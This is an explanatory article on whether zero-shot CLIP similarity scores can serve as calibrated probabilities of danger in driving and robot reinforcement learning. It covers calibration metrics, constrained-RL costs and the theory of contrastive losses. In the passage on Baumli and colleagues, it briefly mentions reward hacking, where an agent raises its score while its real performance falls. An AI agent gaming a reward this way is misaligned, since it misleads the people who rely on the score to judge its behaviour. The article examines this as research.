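# Can zero-shot image-text similarity scores be trusted as probabilities of danger?

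## What are similarity scores, probabilities and calibration?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and it has become a common component of computer vision systems because it can compare a picture with almost any sentence. One newer use is training driving agents in simulators. These agents learn by trial and error, and the simulator usually registers a crash only once it has begun. Several training methods therefore use CLIP to compare each video frame with sentences about danger, and treat a strong match as a warning. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), for example, used the sentence "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

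The comparison produces a number. Whether we can read it as the probability that the car is in danger depends on how CLIP computes it and on what makes a number a probability.

### How CLIP scores an image against a sentence

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. Learned linear maps then give both lists the same number of entries, so each list can be treated as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. CLIP rescales each arrow to length one, and the result is the embedding of the picture or sentence.

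The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when u and v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Since CLIP's embeddings all have length one, the denominator is 1 and the cosine equals u · v.

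Radford and colleagues trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, they computed the cosine similarity between every image and every text, then adjusted both encoders so that true pairs scored high and mismatched pairs scored low. This trained the encoders to match images with their texts within a batch, not to estimate how often any event happens in the world.

The finished model can sort images into categories that nobody trained it on, which is the meaning of "zero-shot". The user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP embeds the image and all the sentences and computes the similarity scores s₁, s₂ and so on. It divides each score by a temperature τ and passes the results through a softmax, a function that makes a list of numbers positive and forces them to sum to one:

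pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

The temperature sets how extreme the outputs are. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07 with a minimum of 0.01. It is usually set to 0.01 when the model is used. *C-TPT* (Yoon et al., 2024), a study of CLIP's calibration, also uses 0.01.

The probability assigned to danger depends heavily on the temperature and on which sentences are compared. In an invented example, a frame has a similarity of 0.25 to "the road ahead is clear" and 0.23 to "the car is about to crash". The softmax gives the crash sentence a probability of 12% at a temperature of 0.01, 43% at 0.07 and 49.5% at 1. If a third sentence, "a car on a racetrack", is added with a similarity of 0.25, the crash sentence's probability at a temperature of 0.01 drops from 12% to 6%, although the frame has not changed.

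Some methods skip the softmax and rescale the cosine to (cos + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. A similarity of 0.23 then becomes 0.615. That number is in the right range for a probability, but so far there is no other reason to treat it as one.

The procedure works well for naming objects. Radford and colleagues reported 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28 million training images. They also found CLIP weak on several tasks closer to driving, including recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car.

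### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Of all the frames to which a score gives a 10% chance of danger, about one in ten should turn out dangerous, and likewise at every other value:

P(danger | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* has this form of the definition for medical risks. Work on image classifiers mostly uses a slightly different one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration for the confidence a network attaches to its top answer: of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. The two come apart when danger is rare. A frame with a 2% chance of danger has "safe" as its top answer, at 98% confidence, and a good record on top answers may then consist almost entirely of safe frames.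 (Even on ordinary photographs CLIP's record is mixed: Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other classifiers and found that CLIP was not consistently the better calibrated.)

"Danger" also has to be defined as an event that someone can check. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested their scores against contact with a barrier at the current step, and separately within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. These events have different frequencies, so one set of scores cannot be calibrated for all of them.

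Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels of calibration in *Calibration*, an article on medical prediction. Mean calibration requires only that the average stated probability equal the overall rate of the event. Weak calibration also requires that the probabilities, on the whole, be neither too extreme nor too close to the overall rate. Moderate calibration is the definition given above. Strong calibration requires stated probabilities to match observed rates for every combination of inputs, which they call utopic.

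A rescaled cosine can fail at the lowest of these levels. In a set of runs on a simulated racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming logged an average rescaled similarity of 0.624 to the danger sentences. By the end of training, the cars in those runs touched a barrier on roughly 3 or 4 steps in every 100. Tetteh and Fleming did not present the 0.624 as a probability, and anyone who did would overstate the rate of contact more than fifteenfold.

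### Discrimination, and how it differs

Discrimination is how well a score ranks dangerous cases above safe ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

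For calibration, a common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by their stated probability, and averages the gap between what the score stated and what happened:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |observed rate in Bₘ − mean stated probability in Bₘ|

Guo and colleagues use the accuracy of the top answer as the observed rate in the formula. For a danger score, the observed rate is the share of dangerous frames in the bin.

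The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for danger and 0 for safety. Lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In a hypothetical long drive, two of every ten frames come just before a crash and the other eight are safe. One score gives each crash frame 60% and each safe frame 40%. It ranks the frames perfectly, but its probabilities are all wrong, because every 60% frame is followed by a crash and no 40% frame is. The table compares this score with the same score divided by 100 and with a constant 20% for every frame.

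| Score | Crash frames (2) | Safe frames (8) | AUC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Same, divided by 100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Constant 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The constant is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between frames. Its Brier score equals the perfect ranker's because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and the constant's lack of discrimination happens to add as much error here as the ranker's poor calibration. Dividing the scores by 100, as in the middle row, does not change the AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The division also halves the ECE, even though frames that always end in a crash now get a score of 0.6%. This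 happens because the ECE is an average over all frames, and most frames are safe, so very low scores are nearly right for them.

Two models can rank patients almost equally well but lead to different treatment decisions if one is poorly calibrated. The 2019 article on calibration describes two British models of heart disease risk, validated on two million patients, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

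When every score above a threshold raises an alarm, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. In the cancer example, a threshold of 10% flagged 578 patients, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, so precision was 72%. There were 434 malignant tumours in all, so recall was 95%.

### Base rate

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Suppose an alarm goes off on 90% of dangerous frames and 10% of safe ones. If half of all frames are dangerous, nine alarms in ten are real. If one frame in a hundred is dangerous, 1,000 frames produce 9 real alarms and 99 false ones, so precision falls to about 8% even though the alarm hasn't changed. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model built in a hospital where a disease is common may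 overstate the risk where it is rare. When an agent is learning, the base rate also changes over time. A car that crashes constantly in its first hour may seldom crash in its tenth, so a score that matched the frequencies early on may not match them later.

### Reward, cost, budget and multiplier

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) so as to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, for whatever the agent should avoid, and a budget d for the cost that an average episode may run up. With J_R as the expected total reward and J_C as the expected total cost, the task is:

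maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed this as the standard formalism for agents that must explore safely. The usual algorithms turn the constraint into a price. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times its cost, a form set out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), and the multiplier λ changes as training goes on:

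λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. In the racing simulator of *Seeing Before Colliding*, each step in contact with a barrier costs 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. If episodes cost 40 on average, λ rises by 15η and contact becomes more expensive to the agent. If they cost 10, λ falls by the same amount, though never below zero.

A budget limits the sum of the scores over an episode, so the size of each score matters as well as their order. If each score were the true probability of contact at that step, the total would on average equal the expected number of contact steps and could be compared directly with the budget of 25. A rescaled cosine of about 0.62 at every step would total about 620 over 1,000 steps, however well the car drove, even if small differences between the scores ranked the steps perfectly by danger.

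### The question in exact form

Let x be a frame that the agent meets during training, and let g be the fixed rule, whether a rescaling, a softmax or a sigmoid, that turns the frame's similarity scores into a number between 0 and 1. The question is whether

P(contact within K steps | g(x) = p) = p

holds for a stated K, over the frames the agent actually meets. *Seeing Before Colliding* came close to assuming that it does. In that paper Tetteh and Fleming modelled the probability of danger as a logistic function of the margin, which is the mean similarity to sentences about safety minus the mean similarity to sentences about danger. They derived from it a weight on the training signal. Three months later, in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, they described the same weight as "a confidence magnitude, not a probability of safety".

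A score can have four different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One is ranking frames well, as the 60-or-40 score does. Another is being calibrated on average, which the constant 20% score achieves without ranking frames.

A score may also be calibrated on the rare dangerous frames, meaning that its high probabilities match how often danger is actually present. Good ranking and a low average error don't guarantee this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 frames are dangerous, and a score assigns 0% to 980 safe frames and 90% to the other 20, which include all 10 dangerous ones. Its AUC is 0.995 and its ECE is 0.008, both excellent, but only half of the frames scored 90% are dangerous, so those scores are 40 percentage points too high.

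Finally, a score might not respond to danger at all. AUC and ECE compare scores with outcomes, so a score can do well on both by following something else in the picture that tends to accompany crashes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, found a pattern of this kind in a CLIP-based score on a simulated racetrack. The score dropped over roughly the last twenty steps before a car hit something, but the drop was large when obstacles were far away and too small to distinguish from zero when they were near. Their controls suggest that the score mostly followed how closely the frame resembled the racetrack scene common to all the sentences. One could fit such a score to crash frequencies on one track with one camera, but there would be no reason to expect the fit to hold on a different track or with a different camera.

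## How do training methods turn similarity into a danger signal?

A learning agent needs a reward or cost at every step, which someone has to define. Writing a formula for "drive safely" by hand is hard, and training a reward model on human feedback takes many ratings. With a frozen CLIP model, whose weights stay fixed while the agent learns, a single sentence is enough to define the reward or cost.

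For safety, timing is a further attraction. The simulator's cost arrives only with the crash, and the multiplier rises only after whole episodes have run over budget. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming argued that this is too late at racing speed, and that a score which climbs as a barrier comes into view would give the agent feedback before the crash. The usual method is not completely blind, though. As Tetteh and Fleming noted in their September 2026 paper, the agent also learns to predict future cost, and this prediction can carry the blame for a collision back to the steps that led up to it. (The same paper found no rise in the score before contact on the racetrack.)

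Similarity scores also need little compute and no labelled frames. The CLIP model in *Seeing Before Colliding* has about 150 million parameters and processes a frame in 7 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, while the car makes a decision every 40 milliseconds. Scoring every frame lengthened training by 15 to 18%. CLIP embeds the sentences only once, and the finished policy drives without CLIP. By comparison, SafeVLA, which fine-tunes a vision-language model to choose the actions itself, has over 7 billion parameters and used about 800,000 demonstrations. Tetteh and Fleming suggest adapting their method to a new task by rewriting the sentences, for instance from "about to crash into the barrier" to "about to drop the object".

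The methods differ in what they do with the cosine, and in whether they call the result a probability.

### Raw similarity as a reward

The plainest construction comes from robotics. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent at each step with the cosine between the embedding u of the current frame and the embedding g of a sentence describing the goal:

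R = cos(u, g)

They also tried a correction called goal-baseline regularisation. It uses a second sentence, with embedding b, that describes the scene in its ordinary state. For a simulated humanoid, the goal might be "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline "a humanoid robot". The corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(u) + (1 − α) · u − g‖²

where proj(u) is the point nearest to u on the straight line through b and g, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 this is the cosine again, because ½‖u − g‖² equals 1 − u · g when both arrows have length one. At α = 1 only the frame's position along the line counts, so anything in the picture that has nothing to do with the difference between the two sentences drops out. The line may also miss something relevant, which is why Rocamonde and colleagues left α adjustable. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

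The humanoid learned five of the eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, and "standing on one leg" and "arms crossed" stayed at 0%. These runs used the cosine similarity without the correction. One of the researchers judged success by watching 100 episodes per pose and counting those in which the robot held the pose for at least half the episode.

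Success depended heavily on the model's size and the simulator's realism. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the robot to kneel with four CLIP models. The largest, ViT-bigG-14, succeeded every time, while the other three scored 0%. The default model in *Seeing Before Colliding* is smaller than two of the three that failed, although a barrier may be easier to recognise than a kneeling robot. Realism mattered too, as CLIP learned from pictures on the internet, which look little like a bare simulator. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

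Rocamonde and colleagues did not call the cosine a probability, and their method doesn't need it to be one. To compare it with human labels they used a measure called EPIC distance, which for their tasks comes down to

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the correct reward. Correlation stays the same if one adds a constant to every score or multiplies them all by a positive number. That suits a reward. In episodes of fixed length, adding 0.3 to the reward at every step changes nothing about which policy is best. A cost that has to stay within a budget has no such freedom.

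### Safe sentences against danger sentences

"A humanoid robot kneeling" describes something one can see. "Driving safely" covers many different scenes, and an accident is easier to describe. An earlier driving method called LORD therefore used only a sentence about what to avoid, and set the reward to 1 − cos(u, danger). Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, argued that this tells the agent too little about what it should do, and combined two sentences:

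R = α · cos(u, safe) − β · cos(u, danger), with α + β = 1

The safe sentence was "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the danger sentence was "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Both weights were 0.5, which makes R half the margin.

Huang and colleagues then clipped R to the range from −0.03 to 0, rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1, and multiplied the result by the car's maximum speed to get a target speed. For example, if a frame has a similarity of 0.22 to the safe sentence and 0.25 to the danger sentence, R is −0.015, which rescales to 0.5, so the target is half the maximum speed. The target is full speed when the two similarities are equal and zero when the similarity to the danger sentence is higher by 0.06 or more.

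The final reward multiplies four factors, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 − |v − v_target| / v_max) · f_centre · f_angle · f_stability

The first is highest when the car drives at its target speed. The other three measure how close the car is to the middle of the lane, how well it lines up with the road, and how steadily it holds its position. They come from the car's own sensors, not from CLIP. Completing the task earns a separate reward.

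The stretched value lies between 0 and 1, but Huang and colleagues call it a normalised reward and do not claim it is a probability. They chose the limits for the stretching, −0.03 and 0, by trial. They also offer a theorem that maximising R leads to desired driving and away from undesired driving. The theorem assumes that CLIP's embeddings "accurately capture the semantic content" of images and sentences, which is in doubt when the similarity is used as a danger score.

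In the driving simulator CARLA, with 20 other cars on the road, the trained agent completed 93% of its test routes at an average of 19 km/h. The best competitor, Revolve, which uses a reward function written by a language model, completed 83%. Huang and colleagues' headline figures are a 10.5% lower collision rate and a 104.6% higher route completion than the best earlier methods. Both match training results, but against different competitors. The collision figure matches the comparison with Revolve (68% of episodes against 76%), and the route figure matches the comparison with a version of LORD that adds a reward for speed (4.4 routes per episode against 2.15).

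Similarity alone achieved little in the baselines. Huang and colleagues adapted the method of Rocamonde and colleagues to driving, and the car averaged 0.2 km/h in testing and completed no routes. LORD averaged 0.17 km/h and also completed none. With an added reward for speed, LORD averaged 18.9 km/h and completed 67% of routes, but 92% of its training episodes included a collision. We cannot tell from these comparisons how much of VLM-RL's success came from the two sentences and how much from the lane and steering terms, which the other similarity methods lacked.

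### Softmax over a list of sentences

Other researchers do describe their scores as probabilities. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents on many goals at once, such as finding an object in a simulated house or opening an app on an Android phone. For each frame, they applied CLIP's usual softmax to the goal and a fixed set of alternatives drawn from the other tasks. They described the goal's share, p, as the probability that the agent had achieved the goal. If p was above a threshold β, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise, the reward was 0.

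This p is a probability relative to a list of goals, so its values across the list add up to one even when the agent has achieved none of them. On a phone's home screen with no app open, a softmax over ten apps still distributes 100% among them. The threshold β makes this less of a problem, since an even split leaves every app at 10%. It also means that p doesn't have to be calibrated. If frames with p = 0.9 showed an achieved goal only 60% of the time, the agent would get the same rewards. All that matters is whether achieved goals mostly fall above β and the rest below it.

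By that standard the method worked. Agents that saw only the CLIP reward also collected more of the true reward during training, though the CLIP reward stayed higher. Baumli and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which an agent keeps raising the score while its real performance falls, and did not see it within their training budget. As model size increased from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the models distinguished achieved from unachieved goals better and produced better agents. The wording of the goals also affected the results.

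Avena, Couto and Costa, in *Reading Risk*, a report from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, applied a similar softmax to danger. They did not train an agent. Their aim was to give driver-assistance systems a warning from dashcam video, using MobileCLIP, a small relative of CLIP. They wrote sentences of three kinds, describing safe driving, low-risk situations such as lane changes in dense traffic, and accidents. A softmax over all the sentences gives each one a share, and the shares of the accident sentences are added up:

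P_acc = Σ pᵢ, over all accident sentences i

They call this number the accident probability (P_acc). It depends on how many sentences of each kind are on the list. Suppose the list has ten sentences of each of the three kinds, and a frame matches all thirty equally well. Its P_acc is 33%. Deleting four of the accident sentences lowers the same frame's P_acc to 23%.

Avena and colleagues tested the score on 466 five-second clips, of which 165 ended in a collision. They measured average precision, the precision of the alarms averaged over all levels of recall. Scoring each frame separately gave 48.6%. Averaging over recent frames helped slightly, with the best of three methods reaching 50.9%. A random ranking would get about 35%, the share of clips with a collision, so the score carries some information about accidents. Four systems trained on labelled accidents scored between 48.1% and 62.2%.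 Correct alarms from the zero-shot score came 2.3 to 2.5 seconds before the accident on average.

None of this tests whether P_acc is a probability. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, and Avena and colleagues did not compare P_acc with how often accidents happened. In one example clip without an accident, P_acc stayed at around 0.2 throughout. They reasonably take the flat line as a sign that the score wouldn't raise a false alarm. As a probability, though, 0.2 would mean a one-in-five chance of an accident during five seconds of uneventful driving.

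### Rescaled similarity as a cost

The methods so far use similarity as a reward or a warning. Tetteh and Fleming used it as a cost in constrained reinforcement learning. Their prompt bank in June 2026 had four sentences about safe driving, such as "the racecar is following the racing line smoothly", and four about danger. One of the danger sentences was "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The other three described a car that had left the track, was hitting an obstacle or was going the wrong way.

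For each frame they rescaled the cosines and averaged them within each group:

r_vlm = average of (cos(u, safe sentence) + 1) / 2

c_vlm = average of (cos(u, danger sentence) + 1) / 2

The first number is used in the reward, and the second is the danger cost, c_vlm. The simulator's own cost counts only contact. Although c_vlm is meant to signal contact, it covers more than that. For example, it should also rise when a car drives the wrong way round an empty track.

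Tetteh and Fleming deliberately chose this over a softmax. A softmax over both groups forces the safe and danger shares to add up to one, so the reward must fall whenever the cost rises. Constrained reinforcement learning treats reward and cost as separate quantities, and a fast lap close to the barrier can be high in both. Separating them makes sense for training, but it removes the softmax, the one step that made the scores behave like probabilities. On the racetrack with the most obstacles, c_vlm averaged about 0.62 and r_vlm was slightly higher. If these were probabilities of danger and safety for the same frame, they would add up to more than 120%.

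The danger cost then enters the update of the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁(J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − θ))

The first two terms are the usual ones. In the third, c̄ is the average of c_vlm over a round of training, η₂ is a step size of 0.01, and θ is a reference level of 0.5. Tetteh and Fleming, who write τ for θ, called this term anticipatory. If frames look dangerous before any collision has happened, λ should rise earlier and increase the penalty for contact.

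The reference level of 0.5 is odd because, after rescaling, it corresponds to a cosine of 0, and CLIP's cosines on these frames were well above that. Tetteh and Fleming justified 0.5 by reporting a median c_vlm of about 0.48 in safe stretches and 0.63 in unsafe ones. Their sample frames do not fit this, since an open track with no obstacles scored 0.619, a track with cones 0.622, and a barrel directly ahead 0.634. With values like these, the third term, which comes from CLIP, is positive however the car drives, but it is also tiny. If the average episode cost is 40 and the budget is 25, the ordinary term adds 0.525 to λ (with their η₁ of 0.035), and the CLIP term adds about 0.0012.

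### The logistic model and its sign

CLIP is more reliable on some frames than on others, so Tetteh and Fleming wanted to trust it less where the two groups of sentences match about equally well. This is where their design makes an explicit claim about probability. With m as the margin, they wrote

Pr(danger | m) = σ(s(m − c))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant c is the margin at which the probability is 50%, and s sets how steeply it changes.

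The printed formula has the wrong sign. The margin m is safe similarity minus danger similarity, so it grows as a frame looks safer. When s is positive, the stated probability of danger grows too. With the default values, s = 100 and c = 0, a frame that matches the safe sentences better by 0.02 gets a danger probability of 88%. Correcting the formula to σ(−s(m − c)) changes this to 12%.

A softmax over two scores at temperature τ is the same as a sigmoid of their difference divided by τ. With the default values s = 100 and c = 0, the printed formula σ(s(m − c)) is therefore CLIP's ordinary softmax at a temperature of 0.01, applied to the two group averages. It returns the safe group's share.

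The median margin rose from 0.011 on the empty racetrack to 0.018 with some obstacles and 0.025 with the most. Tetteh and Fleming took this as evidence that the margin ranks scenes meaningfully. But by their own definition of the margin, the increase means that CLIP scored the harder tracks as a better match for the safe sentences.

### The confidence gate

The sign error does not affect training, because only the confidence gate uses the formula:

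κ = |2σ(s(m − c)) − 1|

If p is the probability of danger, κ is the absolute difference between p and 1 − p. In the example above, κ is 0.76 whether p is 88% or 12%. The gate lets CLIP's signal through when its value is near 1 and suppresses it when its value is near 0.

Tetteh and Fleming presented κ as "Bayes-optimal", meaning the best possible weight given what the margin reveals about danger. That holds only if σ(s(m − c)), with its sign corrected, is the true probability. One could try to make it so by fitting s and c to frames with known outcomes. The default values were not fitted to anything, and the alternative was a rule that uses no outcomes. It takes 500 frames from a car that acts at random and sets

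c = median margin

s = log((1 + κ*) / (1 − κ*)) / IQR

IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the margins, and κ* is the target gate value for a frame whose margin is one IQR above the median. With κ* = 0.5, the hardest racetrack gave c ≈ 0.020 and s ≈ 320, which implies an IQR of only about 0.003.

The June paper called this a maximum-likelihood estimate, but the rule uses no information about whether a frame was dangerous. It gives the median sampled frame a 50% probability of danger on every track, so it rates half of the sampled frames as more likely dangerous than not, whether the car is surrounded by barriers or alone on an empty road. By comparison, contact occurred in about 1% of frames in a test on the hardest racetrack.

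In September, Tetteh and Fleming dropped the claim. Besides stating that κ is not a probability of safety, they wrote that the fitting rule sets the gate's scale "without calibrating a probability". They also described the gate's role more narrowly. The June paper had it weighting both the reward and the cost from CLIP. In the September version it scales only a bonus added to the task reward r:

r + λ_r · κ · r_vlm, with λ_r = 0.1

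Here λ_r is a fixed weight, unrelated to the multiplier. The simulator's cost is unchanged, and the multiplier update uses c_vlm without the gate.

The gate works as a measure of confidence, but because κ ignores direction, this bonus is almost as large for a confident match with danger as for a confident match with safety. Suppose three frames all have a similarity of 0.23 to the danger sentences, and similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21 to the safe ones. With the default gate, the safest-looking frame gets a bonus of 0.048, the ambiguous one gets none, and the most dangerous-looking one gets 0.046.

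### Other routes into training

Tetteh and Fleming also tried adding the danger score directly to the simulator's cost, as c_env + α · c_vlm. This is where an uncalibrated score has the most direct effect, since every frame then uses up some of the budget, including frames of an empty road. In another variant, the score multiplies the gap between predicted cost and budget in the multiplier update:

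λ ← λ + η · g(c_vlm, κ) · (V_C − d)

V_C is the agent's prediction of its future cost, and g is a weight computed from the danger score and the gate. If g grows with the danger score, dangerous-looking frames make λ rise faster when the car is over budget. They also make λ fall faster when the car is under budget, which is presumably unintended.

Some recent systems use vision-language models for safety without relying on this kind of similarity cost. Tetteh and Fleming mention two. VLM-SAFE (2025) applies a vision-language model's guidance to imagined futures from a learned simulator. A 2026 system by Chen and Chandra uses a vision-language model to adjust a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps a robot within a safe set of states.

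One can also ask a model about danger outright. In June, Tetteh and Fleming replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it whether each frame showed "driving danger or imminent collision" and compared its scores for the words "yes" and "no":

c_vlm = σ(log Σ exp(yes scores) − log Σ exp(no scores))

This is the model's own probability of answering "yes" when the only choices are "yes" and "no", so calling it a probability is more justified than calling a rescaled cosine one. Tetteh and Fleming called the result "calibrated and consistent" because its average stayed between 0.60 and 0.64 at four points in each of three training runs. That shows consistency but not calibration, since a score fixed at 0.62 would pass the same test. By the end of those runs, the cars were touching something on 2% to 8% of steps. "Danger" is a broader category than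 contact, which may explain some of the gap between the score and the contact rate, but nobody had checked the score against any count of dangerous frames.

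## Does contrastive training produce a probability?

Contrastive training does involve a probability. For each image in a training batch, CLIP gives every text in the batch a probability of being the one that came with that image, and training raises the probability of the right text. A danger score is computed with the same network but a different list of texts, such as eight sentences about a racecar, and often without the softmax. Whether the result can still be interpreted as a probability depends on what the similarity score estimates after training.

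### What the score estimates

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the loss behind CLIP, which they named InfoNCE. They used it to train networks that predict later parts of a recording or an image from earlier parts. In CLIP's version, a batch holds N images x₁ to x_N with their texts t₁ to t_N, and the image half of the loss is

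L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s(x, t) is the similarity score and τ is the temperature. The fraction in brackets is the softmax probability of the matching text. CLIP adds a corresponding term for the probability of the matching image given each text.

To find the scores that make this loss as small as possible, take one image x and the N texts in its batch. One text came with x, so it is a draw from p(t|x), the distribution of texts that accompany such an image. The others came with other images, so they are draws from p(t), the distribution of texts overall. Bayes' rule then gives the true probability that text i is the right one:

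P(i is right) = p(tᵢ|x) · Πₗ≠ᵢ p(tₗ) / Σⱼ [ p(tⱼ|x) · Πₗ≠ⱼ p(tₗ) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the p(tₗ) leaves

P(i is right) = ratio(x, tᵢ) / Σⱼ ratio(x, tⱼ), where ratio(x, t) = p(t|x) / p(t) = p(x, t) / (p(x) p(t))

This quantity is the density ratio. It compares how often an image and a text occur together with how often they would if texts were paired with images at random. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and that happens when exp(s/τ) is proportional to the ratio:

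s(x, t)/τ = log ratio(x, t) + C

With the image half alone, C could differ from image to image, because a factor common to all the texts cancels in the softmax, and with the text half alone, C could likewise differ from text to text. To satisfy both halves, C must be the same constant for every image and text. The batch size N does not appear in the result, as van den Oord and colleagues pointed out, so a larger batch does not change what the ideal score means.

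Suppose that captions about an imminent crash accompany 1 in 10,000 images overall, but 1 in 50 of the images that look like a certain frame (the numbers are invented). The probability of such a caption for an image like that frame is 2%, which is 200 times the overall frequency. The score estimates the logarithm of 200, which is 5.3, plus C. To turn 200 into a probability, one has to multiply it by the overall frequency, which the score does not contain.

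The loss doesn't determine C either. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a modified loss, InfoNCE-anchor, that allows consistent estimates of the density ratio. It gave better estimates of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, but it did not improve self-supervised representations. Networks can evidently learn good embeddings without accurate density ratios, so CLIP's accuracy at naming objects is only weak evidence that its ratios are accurate.

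Even a perfect estimate of p(t|x) would be the probability that someone on the internet put this text next to this picture, not the probability that the text is true. Hardly anyone captions an ordinary stretch of motorway "the road is clear with no car accidents", even when it is true. Photographs captioned "about to crash" have the opposite problem, since people probably publish them mostly when the crash did happen.

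### When a softmax over sentences is a posterior

A user who scores a frame against K sentences wants the probability of each of K situations, given the frame. If p(k) is the probability of situation k before anyone looks at the frame, Bayes' rule gives

P(k | x) = p(k) · ratio(x, tₖ) / Σⱼ p(j) · ratio(x, tⱼ)

An ideal CLIP's softmax, at its training temperature, gives

softmaxₖ = ratio(x, tₖ) / Σⱼ ratio(x, tⱼ)

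The constant C cancels in the softmax, which is an advantage over the raw cosine. The two formulas agree when all the situations are equally likely beforehand, so that every p(k) is the same. Bayes' rule also requires that exactly one of the situations holds, so the sentences must be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. Each sentence must also represent its situation, meaning that images captioned with it look like images of the situation itself.

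On a racetrack, safe and dangerous frames are far from equally likely. If a softmax over one safe and one danger sentence gives danger 88%, but only 1 frame in 100 is dangerous, correcting for that base rate lowers the 88% to about 7%.

The sentences in a prompt bank also overlap. A car can be off the track and about to hit a barrier, but a softmax treats these two true sentences as mutually exclusive and divides the probability between them. The goals that Baumli and colleagues gave their agents overlap too, since an agent in a simulated house can achieve two "find" goals at once by standing near two objects.

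Averaging cosines within a group of sentences, as the confidence gate does, causes a different problem. Under the ideal reading each cosine is a logarithm, so averaging cosines amounts to taking the geometric mean of the ratios. Finding the probability that any one of several mutually exclusive danger sentences applies requires adding the ratios instead. Suppose four safe sentences each have a similarity of 0.25, three danger sentences have 0.22, and one danger sentence, the one about the barrier, has 0.30. The averages are 0.25 for safe and 0.24 for danger, and at a temperature of 0.01 the sigmoid of their scaled difference gives a danger score of 27%. With the same similarities and temperature, adding up the softmax shares of the danger sentences, as Avena and colleagues did for dashcam clips, gives 97%.

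### SigLIP's yes-or-no probability

A softmax can only compare texts with each other. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained a CLIP-like model, SigLIP, that judges each image-text pair by itself. For every combination of an image and a text in the batch, the model gives the probability that the two belong together:

P(matched | x, t) = σ(a · s(x, t) + b)

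where σ is the sigmoid, a is a learned scale (the inverse of a temperature) and b is a learned bias. Training raises this probability for matched pairs and lowers it for all the others.

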